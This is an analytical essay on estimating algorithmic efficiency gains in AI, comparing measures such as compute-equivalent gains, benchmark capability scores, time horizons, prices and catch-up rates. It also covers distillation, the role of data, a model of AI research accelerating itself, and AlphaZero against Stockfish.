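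In both versions, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the total. In the first version, the two together gave a 2,700-fold gain, and everything else gave a 2.6-fold gain. Their share was therefore 89% on a logarithmic scale, which allows factors that multiply to be added.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other people's experiments that mixture-of-experts designs save at most about half the training compute.

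They then consider a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same recipe and a growing budget. Measured against LSTMs, the models' compute-equivalent gain grows about 63% a year. Measured against dense Transformers, the gain stays at twofold, so its growth rate is 0%. Measured against Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule, the growth rate changes from year to year.

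The published exponents do not quite reproduce the 63%. At 4.1-fold growth in compute, they give 48% a year measured in the LSTM's compute and 73% measured in the Transformer's. The contrast with 0% holds at any of these rates.

The 63% growth rate describes the developer's advantage over using LSTMs, which it never intended to use. After five years that advantage has grown 11-fold, but the developer's recipe has not improved. Even if the gain over LSTMs were certain to keep growing exponentially, that would be no reason to expect any improvement on current methods. The best method in use today is therefore the useful reference for a forecast that starts from today's models. An old reference is better suited to explaining past progress, as long as nobody projects its growth rate forward as a rate of invention.

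It is hard to separate the effects of scale and time in statistical studies of past models because compute grew over the years. If a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, the yearly term in an equation that has no other improvement term will tend to include that growth.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The experiments were tiny by modern standards. The final runs took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Even the 26-fold gap that the paper reports at a loss of 4.4 involves some extrapolation, because by the fitted curve an LSTM would need around 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that loss, more than any LSTM run used.

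To see how much the slopes mattered, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the 22,000-fold estimate. The claim that LSTMs scale worse is much safer than any particular total.

Their LSTM may also be weaker than it had to be. They searched for good learning rates at each size but took most other settings from a 2017 study of small LSTMs, and they tested only one- and two-layer versions. Poor settings can make an algorithm look worse than it is, as happened with SGD. Researchers long thought it inherently inferior to Adam, AdamW's predecessor, for training Transformers, until a recent study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Better settings for large LSTMs might also be found, but few people have a reason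 to look for them.

All models read sequences of only 128 tokens, which may have helped the LSTM because Transformers seem to have a larger advantage on long texts.

Outside evidence is mixed. An earlier study of speech models also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. But translation experiments found little difference in how well various designs, including a hybrid of the two, used additional data, and theoretical work has mostly attributed the exponent to the data. The Transformer's exponent of about 0.093 looks sound, since an independent study found values between 0.092 and 0.106, but the LSTM's exponent has had no comparable check.

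Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data quality. They cite one study that claims a tenfold efficiency gain for a new collection of web text, although most common collections in that study were within a factor of three of each other. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the effect of switching from GPT-2's model recipe to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the effect of switching from 2019's training text to 2025's. The result seems to favour data, though the piece calls the simplest version of that conclusion naive. If better data also steepened the curves, it would account for some of the growth that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to architecture.

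### Tests on slightly larger models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides inventions into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. From published results, it estimates gains of 20- to 50-fold from the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, both of which it classes as compute-dependent. It estimates gains of about 1.7-fold each from layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which it classes as compute-independent.

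Such estimates are probably too high. The 11-fold figure, for instance, comes from comparing the chip-hours that two developers used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many ways besides their use of mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a technique generally report larger savings than later papers that use it as a baseline. They estimate the savings from mixture-of-experts at no more than twofold and those from rotary encoding at 1.44-fold.

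Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each and counted how many steps each variant needed to match the plain model.

| Technique | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on graphics chips) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
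| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The bottom two techniques hurt the smaller model and had little net effect on the larger one, as the researchers had predicted. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. If they were independent of compute, the gain should have stayed about the same. Two sizes are too few to tell whether it would keep shrinking. The models were also trained for only 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs roughly 600,000 to finish learning, so some of these gains may only reflect faster early learning.

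The result for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong. The sparse-attention model's lowest loss was 3.418, below the plain model's 3.542, so it should have matched the plain model's loss early and scored above 1. The experiment supports the idea that a technique's value changes with scale, but it does not establish which techniques belong in which group.

### If the slope for general ability also changes

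Loss measures text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and modelled it as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise b but don't change k, the benefit of extra compute. Under that assumption, the compute needed for a given capability falls at the same rate at every scale. They acknowledge that k might change too, in which case the compute needed could fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to test this.

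If a new method had a slope k just 10% higher than the old one's, its compute-equivalent gain would be 2.5 times as large when the new method used 10²⁵ FLOP as when it used 10²¹. The researchers who estimated k from three families of Llama models got values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. The newest family had the lowest value, which would seem to mean that extra compute had become less useful, but they are suspicious of that value and can't explain it. These estimates vary too much to reveal a 10% change in slope.

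### Small developers and slower growth in compute

If the fitted curves are right, the same published ideas improve efficiency far more for developers who train with more compute. Switching from an LSTM to a modern Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 15 for someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP and by a factor of thousands for someone training with 10²³. Hobbyists and university groups with a small, fixed amount of compute have therefore seen much slower progress than the headline rate, and most of it came from modest improvements that work at any scale.

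Slower growth in compute would also reduce the measured rate. In the example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the gain rises 33% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, 15% when compute doubles each year, and not at all when compute is constant. A forecaster who had recorded the 33% as algorithmic progress might therefore wrongly expect it to continue during a freeze on compute. New methods could still add to efficiency during a freeze.

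It is harder to say whether those new methods would keep arriving, because discovering a method can take a very different amount of compute from benefiting from it. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues in a newsletter for Epoch AI that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so limits on hardware would slow their discovery. Tom Davidson, who led the earlier work on compute-equivalent gains, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100 chips.

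*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) supports Davidson's side. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Developers could have produced half of them without exceeding the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count weights the Transformer the same as a new activation function, so half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the gains. However, the smaller of the two original Transformers took only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, so even an invention whose value depends heavily on scale may take little compute to find.

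Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the importance of scale-dependent methods as moderate evidence that efforts to limit algorithmic progress without limiting compute would fail, since growing compute budgets would keep making existing methods more valuable. It finds only weak evidence that past progress is an invalid guide to the future. That seems reasonable while compute keeps growing at its historical pace, because a trend that mixes invention with scale can continue as long as both do. The past trend is a much weaker guide to a period when compute budgets level off.

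## Estimates for language models and their effect on forecasts

Recent estimates of efficiency progress in language models range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each estimate holds fixed, and even similar estimates may measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the 22,000-fold total, held the level of text prediction fixed. Ho and colleagues held a general capability score fixed. The MIRI estimate follows the models that needed the least training compute to reach each score on a public index. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the time horizon, a measure devised at METR, an evaluation nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Gundlach,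 Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models instead of training them. The lowest estimate comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's small experiments on training recipes and text.

| Estimate | Level held fixed | Comparison set | Reference | Costs counted | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text-prediction loss | About 230 published models, 2012–2023 | Earlier models, through a fitted equation | Training | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
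| Ho and colleagues | Score combining 38 benchmarks | Record-setting models, except distilled ones | Three Llama families | Final training run | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Thresholds on a ten-benchmark index | Models from 2023–2025 with usable compute estimates | First model past each threshold | Main training run | 16- or 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | Non-Chinese models with compute estimates | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families | Training | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 |
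| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on graduate-level science questions | Best-value open-weight models, 2024–2025 | Earlier open-weight models | Use, inferred from prices | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Score on ten easy benchmarks | One public recipe and text collection per year | GPT-2's recipe and text | Training, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 |

The ranges are not comparable either. The MIRI range is its analyst's personal 80% interval around a best guess of 20-fold, while the narrow range in the last row covers only the noise in a set of small experiments.

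### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because old models fail nearly all of a hard test and new ones pass nearly all of an easy one. Ho and colleagues got around this by fitting one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit higher scores 73%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The estimated capabilities are 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5.

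The next step is to estimate k, the rate at which capability rises with the natural logarithm of compute. Models within a Llama family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of compute for each family and took the slope. The average over three families of four models was 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

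They then subtracted k × ln(compute) from every model's capability. The remainder reflects the quality of the model's methods and data, and it rose by 0.297 a year among record-setting models. Achieving the same increase through compute alone would take about six times as much compute, or e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168).

An error in k affects this result twice. Record capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year over the same period. If k is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.30 of the rise and methods account for 0.25, which is equivalent to a 3.5-fold increase in compute. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.18, and the remaining 0.37 is equivalent to a 22-fold increase, because each unit of capability requires more compute. The published results for the two Llama families with these slopes are 4-fold and 20-fold. The result therefore depends mostly on twelve models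 from one company.

The estimate also depends on which models are treated as record-holders. It rose from 6-fold to 9-fold when Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

### Time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues used the same logic with a different measure of ability. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a 1% increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%. Written as logarithmic yearly rates,

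growth from algorithms = growth in time horizon ÷ 0.454 − growth in compute

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a continuous rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing this by 0.454 gives 2.62, and subtracting 1.50 for 4.5-fold annual growth in compute leaves about 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, or threefold growth a year. Their own data give 1.265, or 3.5-fold.

They note that this estimate is close to the older one from text prediction, although it also includes gains from post-training. The agreement depends on the period used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a METR series in which time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Putting that pace into the formula, with everything else unchanged, gives about 16-fold a year. Some of the faster growth may come from models that reason for longer, which uses compute that the formula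 leaves out.

The 0.454 figure is also uncertain. It comes from only two model families, the Llama measurements were less careful than METR's usual ones, and the curves flatten somewhat for the largest models. If extra compute helps less at the frontier, the formula divides by a smaller number and gives a higher estimate of algorithmic progress.

### Prices

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of a capability as the price a customer pays to run a benchmark once. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Counting tokens matters for reasoning models, which may be cheap per token but write many more tokens. The researchers kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and estimated how fast the price fell with the score held constant.

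On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year. Shrinking profit margins could explain part of that, so the calculation was repeated for open-weight models, which face more competition because anyone can download and run them. Their price fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2-fold a year. The figure for a test of competition mathematics was 3.3.

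The divisor assumes that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year. But the title of the Epoch AI analysis cited for it gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would make the divisor 1.3 and the result about 3.5. The choice of models to compare has a larger effect. When all open-weight models are included, rather than only the best-value ones, the science-question figure after the hardware adjustment is 0.85, which would mean that the computation needed for a given score rose slightly.

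How fast prices fell also depended on the performance level. Before adjustment for hardware, they fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

### The catch-up estimate

MIRI's analyst used what looks like the most direct method. The analyst measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took most of the compute figures from Epoch AI. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), the analyst listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. The analyst then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach that threshold fell each year.

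| Threshold | Models on the line | Fall per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold | 0 |

The weights are the analyst's judgement of how reliable each line is. The weighted average of the logarithms gives 57-fold a year, rounded to 60. The median threshold gives 16-fold.

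A critic of the estimate argued that the high figure came from two starting models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model would look efficient by comparison. When the analyst excluded both models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted figure fell to 44-fold. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but noted that two models out of dozens had still changed the result considerably.

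The weights are a bigger weakness, because the 45-point threshold contributes 30% of the weighted total. Leaving it out cuts the 57-fold figure to 25-fold, and weighting all twelve thresholds equally gives 30-fold. Grok 3 was the first model to pass the 45-point threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less compute. The analyst acknowledged that developers did not discover a tenfold efficiency improvement in that week.

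The lack of data on closed models may have made this worse. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but there is no good estimate of its compute. Including it would have lowered the starting point. The analyst agreed and said estimating compute for such models was too much work for the project. The critic expected missing models to bias the estimate downwards in most other cases.

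The critic and the analyst disagreed more about the spread of the results. Under different rules for admitting compute estimates, individual thresholds gave yearly falls from 1.15-fold to more than 10¹⁶-fold. The critic concluded that the method was unreliable. The analyst replied that the spread meant only that no precise number could be trusted, and that most results were still above the threefold rate the analyst had previously believed. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix. They got falls from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and considered the method too unreliable for their main result.

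The estimate also ignores the compute used to run models. The analyst compared two Qwen models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one scored higher with a tenth of the training compute, which amounts to a 40-fold efficiency gain per year. But it writes out long reasoning and cost more to run on the benchmarks. The analyst thinks this omission is minor when the concern is misuse, since the cost per task is small; one study put the cost of a successful cyber exploit at about $24. The critic replied that the cost of running models does matter for the hardest tasks that have economic value today.

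The median seems the better summary, because one unusual threshold can't change it much. By the end of the exchange, the analyst and the critic had similar forecasts. For the year to September 2026, the analyst predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

### Why copying can be faster than leading

The compute needed to catch up can fall 16-fold a year even when progress at the frontier is much slower. Suppose a laboratory in a hurry reaches a new level of performance with 10²⁵ FLOP, when a careful developer using the same known methods could have done it with 2 × 10²⁴. Over the next year, better methods cut the requirement threefold, and a follower cuts it threefold again by training on the first model's answers. The follower needs 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 45 times less than the leader used, though methods improved only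 threefold.

Followers also have the advantage of knowing that the goal is reachable, and they may know roughly how the leader reached it. The calculation also selects the model that used the least compute at each date, so models with underestimated compute will tend to set the record.

A laboratory trying to reach a level that nobody has reached can't make an earlier success more efficient or learn from a better model. But extra compute may yield smaller and smaller gains at the frontier. If so, a modest improvement in method could have the same effect as adding a very large amount of compute, as it did near the accuracy ceiling in image recognition.

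### The teacher's compute

DistilBERT was trained on the outputs of a larger model, a method called distillation. The usual count of training compute leaves out the larger model, or teacher. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters might train on a trillion tokens written by a teacher with 100 billion parameters, which itself trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| What the analyst counts | Compute (FLOP) |
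|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × 10²² |
| The same, plus writing its training text | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |

Generating the text takes more than three times as much compute as training on it. The whole chain takes about 150 times as much compute as the small model's training run.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to measure how a model's ability relates to the compute used in its final training run. MIRI's analyst included them, arguing that existing models will help train future ones by default, so a forecast of how fast others catch up should account for that help. Both choices suit their purposes, but excluding distilled models is hard because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

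Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the developer. A company that has already trained the teacher for other reasons needs another 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, while a newcomer without access to any such model needs 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Distillation also affects estimates based on prices. A model may be cheap to run because of expensive training elsewhere. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much in training.

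### How much of the progress is data

Better training text, like a better network, can save compute and carry over work from earlier models, which developers use to write and filter text. Epoch AI counts data as part of software progress and considers "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. Millidge (2025), in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues from experience in the field that better data has had far more effect in recent years than nearly all improvements to networks and training rules. But he sees signs that this is changing, pointing to reinforcement learning, new attention designs and the new optimiser Muon.

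Byrnes (2026) notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that three well-known estimates are suspiciously close. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues used prices to find a yearly improvement of about threefold. Byrnes thinks each figure describes something different.

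He sorts progress into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself, have probably saved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Techniques that let models handle long texts are probably very important, but he does not know how to put a number on them.
- Tuning for particular chips takes constant work but has a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
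- Better data includes text from human experts and distillation from larger models.
- Changes such as reasoning, tool use and image input add abilities, and no efficiency factor describes them well.

On this account, the eight-month halving time mostly reflects the growing advantage of Transformers as compute budgets increased. The price figure mostly reflects distillation, because small models improve whenever their teacher models do.

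Byrnes suspects that Amodei's fourfold figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys many more chips, and the larger cluster runs at only 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They have made the cluster 1.5 times as productive, but multiplying that gain by the full growth in chips would overstate the total gain.

As a check, Byrnes divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of reproducing GPT-2 into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from data. The factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit his account rather than measuring them. He describes himself as far from an expert and wrote the piece quickly. His argument about double counting doesn't depend on those numbers and is the most useful part of the piece for a forecaster who multiplies software gains by hardware gains.

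Patel and Han, writing for Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, used an experiment to separate the gains from newer training text and newer training recipes. They trained small models on combinations of seven public recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

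They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. In compute terms, however, the gains overlap a lot. The separate gains, 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from the recipe, multiply to 44-fold, but the measured joint gain is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If the data changes first, it contributes 12-fold and the recipe adds only 1.25-fold. If the recipe changes first, it contributes 3.7-fold and the data adds fourfold. Data's share of the joint gain therefore ranges from 52% to 92% on a logarithmic scale, depending on the order, much as the hardware share in chess depended on which upgrade came first.

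The benchmarks also favour certain kinds of text. They are mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and models trained on a 2020 collection rich in code, patents and legal opinions scored lower on them than models trained on the 2019 text. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently. One reader objected that text prediction would have been a better measure, but Patel and Han had ruled it out because each model had trained on different text, so no fixed sample would be a fair test.

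Patel and Han give reasons to expect better data to help less at larger scale. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can learn almost anything useful. Many network improvements also keep large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments. The experiments do not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, and Patel and Han credit reinforcement learning with much of the progress of the last two years.

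If data did drive most of the past gains, future progress could slow as developers run out of unused text. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that many of these data improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise concludes that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not prevent it.

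### How long a thousandfold shortfall lasts

Suppose a task needs 1,000 times as much training compute as a developer can afford. If better methods divide the compute needed by a constant factor r each year, the developer can afford the task after ln(1,000) ÷ ln(r) years. If the developer's compute also grows, r is multiplied by the yearly growth factor.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years with compute fixed | Years with compute growing 4.5-fold a year |
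|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The choice between 3-fold and 60-fold changes the forecast by more than four years if compute is fixed, but by about a year and a half if compute is growing. Disagreements about efficiency therefore matter most in forecasts that assume compute stops growing or is capped.

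The last two rows are catch-up rates, so they apply only if somebody has already done the task.

The middle column also assumes that methods would keep improving at the same pace without more compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, however, algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would keep slowing, and a gap that closes in 6.3 years at a steady threefold rate would take longer to close.

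### Whether AI research could accelerate itself

Tadepalli studies the case in which efficiency matters most, a software-driven intelligence explosion. He defines this as AI progress that keeps accelerating through AI's own contribution to research, with the amount of compute and the number of human researchers fixed. In his model, AI must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough that they don't slow overall progress. The compute needed to run AI must also fall quickly enough, because a fixed stock of chips can support more automated researchers only if each needs less compute.

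He expresses the second condition as a ratio, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the ratio is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of about 0.86), so efficiency has to improve faster than that for the ratio to exceed 1.

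His efficiency rate is a weighted average of four estimates.

| Source | Logarithmic rate per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model prices | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for text prediction | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

Dividing the average of 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The equivalent figure for taking over human tasks is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

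Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from their ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only reflect published evidence that is noisy and comes from past conditions. The more informative result is that the outcome depends strongly on efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true efficiency rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

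The central figure is so close to 1 that ordinary choices about baselines can move it above or below 1. Using only the price estimate gives 1.36. Removing the scale-independent estimate and keeping the other weights in proportion gives 1.26. Using the 1.57-fold rate from Patel and Han gives 0.52, while the sixfold rate from Ho and colleagues gives 2.1. Those last two rates are for training, but the model's input is the cost of use, so using either rate requires an argument that training costs and usage costs fall at the same pace.

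The efficiency and staffing rates also cover different periods. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues treat that compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-driven explosion by assumption. The two papers can therefore use similar rates of past progress and still reach completely different conclusions about what would happen if compute were held fixed.

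### Choosing a baseline for the question

Forethought distinguishes three questions: whether AI could take off with compute held constant, what drove past improvements, and, more narrowly, what drove improvements in text prediction. The third has the most data but is the furthest from what most forecasters want to know.

A forecast of when others will copy an ability should measure catch-up progress from the compute the first system actually used. It should include distilled models if the copiers will have access to a teacher model. The MIRI median of 16-fold is a reasonable starting point, but the forecaster should adjust it for how inefficiently the first system used compute. The compute needed for an ability will fall faster if the ability first appeared in a model like Grok 3 than if it first appeared in a model that used compute efficiently. The fall will be slower if the copiers lack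 a teacher or must reproduce one themselves.

A forecast of a new ability, which starts from today's best methods, should add the expected growth in compute but may not need an efficiency factor. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. That fivefold range is much narrower than the 1- to 50-fold range for compute savings. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was 0.88 units. Another step of that size would take 1.6 years at the recent overall pace. With compute fixed, it would take about three years, with a range from 1.8 to 8.8 years.

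How many automated researchers a stock of chips can support depends on how much compute a model needs, including every token of reasoning, to do work of a fixed quality. Estimates of training efficiency are a poor substitute for measuring this. The closest available estimate is the 3.2-fold annual figure from Gundlach and colleagues, although it is based on answering science questions rather than doing research. At that rate, chips that run 10,000 automated researchers this year could run 32,000 of the same quality next year.

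A laboratory may prefer better AI researchers to more copies of the current ones. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. If compute per task rose at the same pace, the chips that run 10,000 copies of this year's best model would run about 560 to 3,300 copies of next year's.

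## Whether specialised programs set a bound for general learners

A pocket calculator multiplies two 15-digit numbers with roughly ten trillion times fewer operations than a large language model. A forecaster might treat the calculator's operation count as a limit that language models can't go below, or as the level their counts will fall towards. Both ideas are easier to judge if we separate three quantities for a task at a fixed capability level.

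- N is the compute that the best known specialised program needs.
- G is the compute that the best known general learner needs.
- O is the true minimum, the least compute with which any possible program could do the task, whether or not anyone has discovered it.

Every known program is also a possible one, so O can't be larger than N or G. The definitions don't determine whether N or G is larger.

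Three claims about these quantities are easy to confuse, and none is right as stated: that G can never fall below N, that G ÷ N measures the room left for improvement, and that G can't fall faster than N. The second is close to right.

### The best known program and the best possible one

G can never fall below O, but it can fall below N if people have missed a better method, as they once did even for multiplication. The school method takes about n² single-digit multiplications for two n-digit numbers, and in 1960 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do substantially better. Anatoly Karatsuba, a student at his seminar, found a substantially better one within a week. He split each number in half and got the product from three half-size multiplications instead of four. Splitting the halves again in the same way, down to single digits, multiplies two 1,024-digit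 numbers with about 59,000 single-digit multiplications instead of about a million.

Only a proof can show that N has reached O. Such proofs exist for some simple tasks. To sort 20 items by comparing pairs, a program must distinguish 20! possible orderings, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. The program therefore needs at least 62 comparisons in the worst case. Nobody has a useful proof of this kind for playing chess at a given rating, or for most other tasks that AI forecasters care about.

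The claim that G can't fall below N is also true by definition if N covers every program that does the task. A general learner used for a single task is one of those programs, so N falls whenever a learner sets a new record. The claim is informative only if N is limited to programs that specialists produced without the learner's help.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The best-known test case is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of a game and improved by playing against itself. DeepMind used the same training method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go but trained a separate network for each, so the method is fairly general even though each trained network is specialised to one game.

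Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the first match in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions. Both engines had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into how it chooses when to spend more time on a move. Stockfish also had too little memory for its 64 parallel threads, and the version was a year old. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero had far more powerful hardware.

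A longer paper in *Science* (2018) answered most of these complaints. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 times as much memory as before, a table of solved endgames and normal tournament time limits. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with an opening book.

The hardware dispute is harder to settle because the two programs use very different kinds of computation. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks. The estimates below assume 3 billion operations for each run of AlphaZero's network, based on its layer sizes, and 10 billion simple operations a second for each of Stockfish's cores.

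| Quantity | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Operations per position (estimate) | 3 billion | 7,000 |
| Operations per second (estimate) | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹¹ |

AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but used about 400 times as many operations. Its match score corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. At the usual 70 points per doubling of compute, one doubling might have let Stockfish catch up. Even if each doubling added only 15 points under these conditions, 11 times the compute would have been enough. Measured in operations per use, G was therefore probably still well above N.

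AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, though it still used about 40 times as many operations. But the *Science* paper compares one of AlphaZero's chips to a high-end consumer graphics card, so AlphaZero may well have been more efficient in seconds or dollars. If training counts, Stockfish was far more efficient. AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 5,000 TPUs to generate games. This took around 10²² operations, enough to run Stockfish's 44-core machine for about 700 years.

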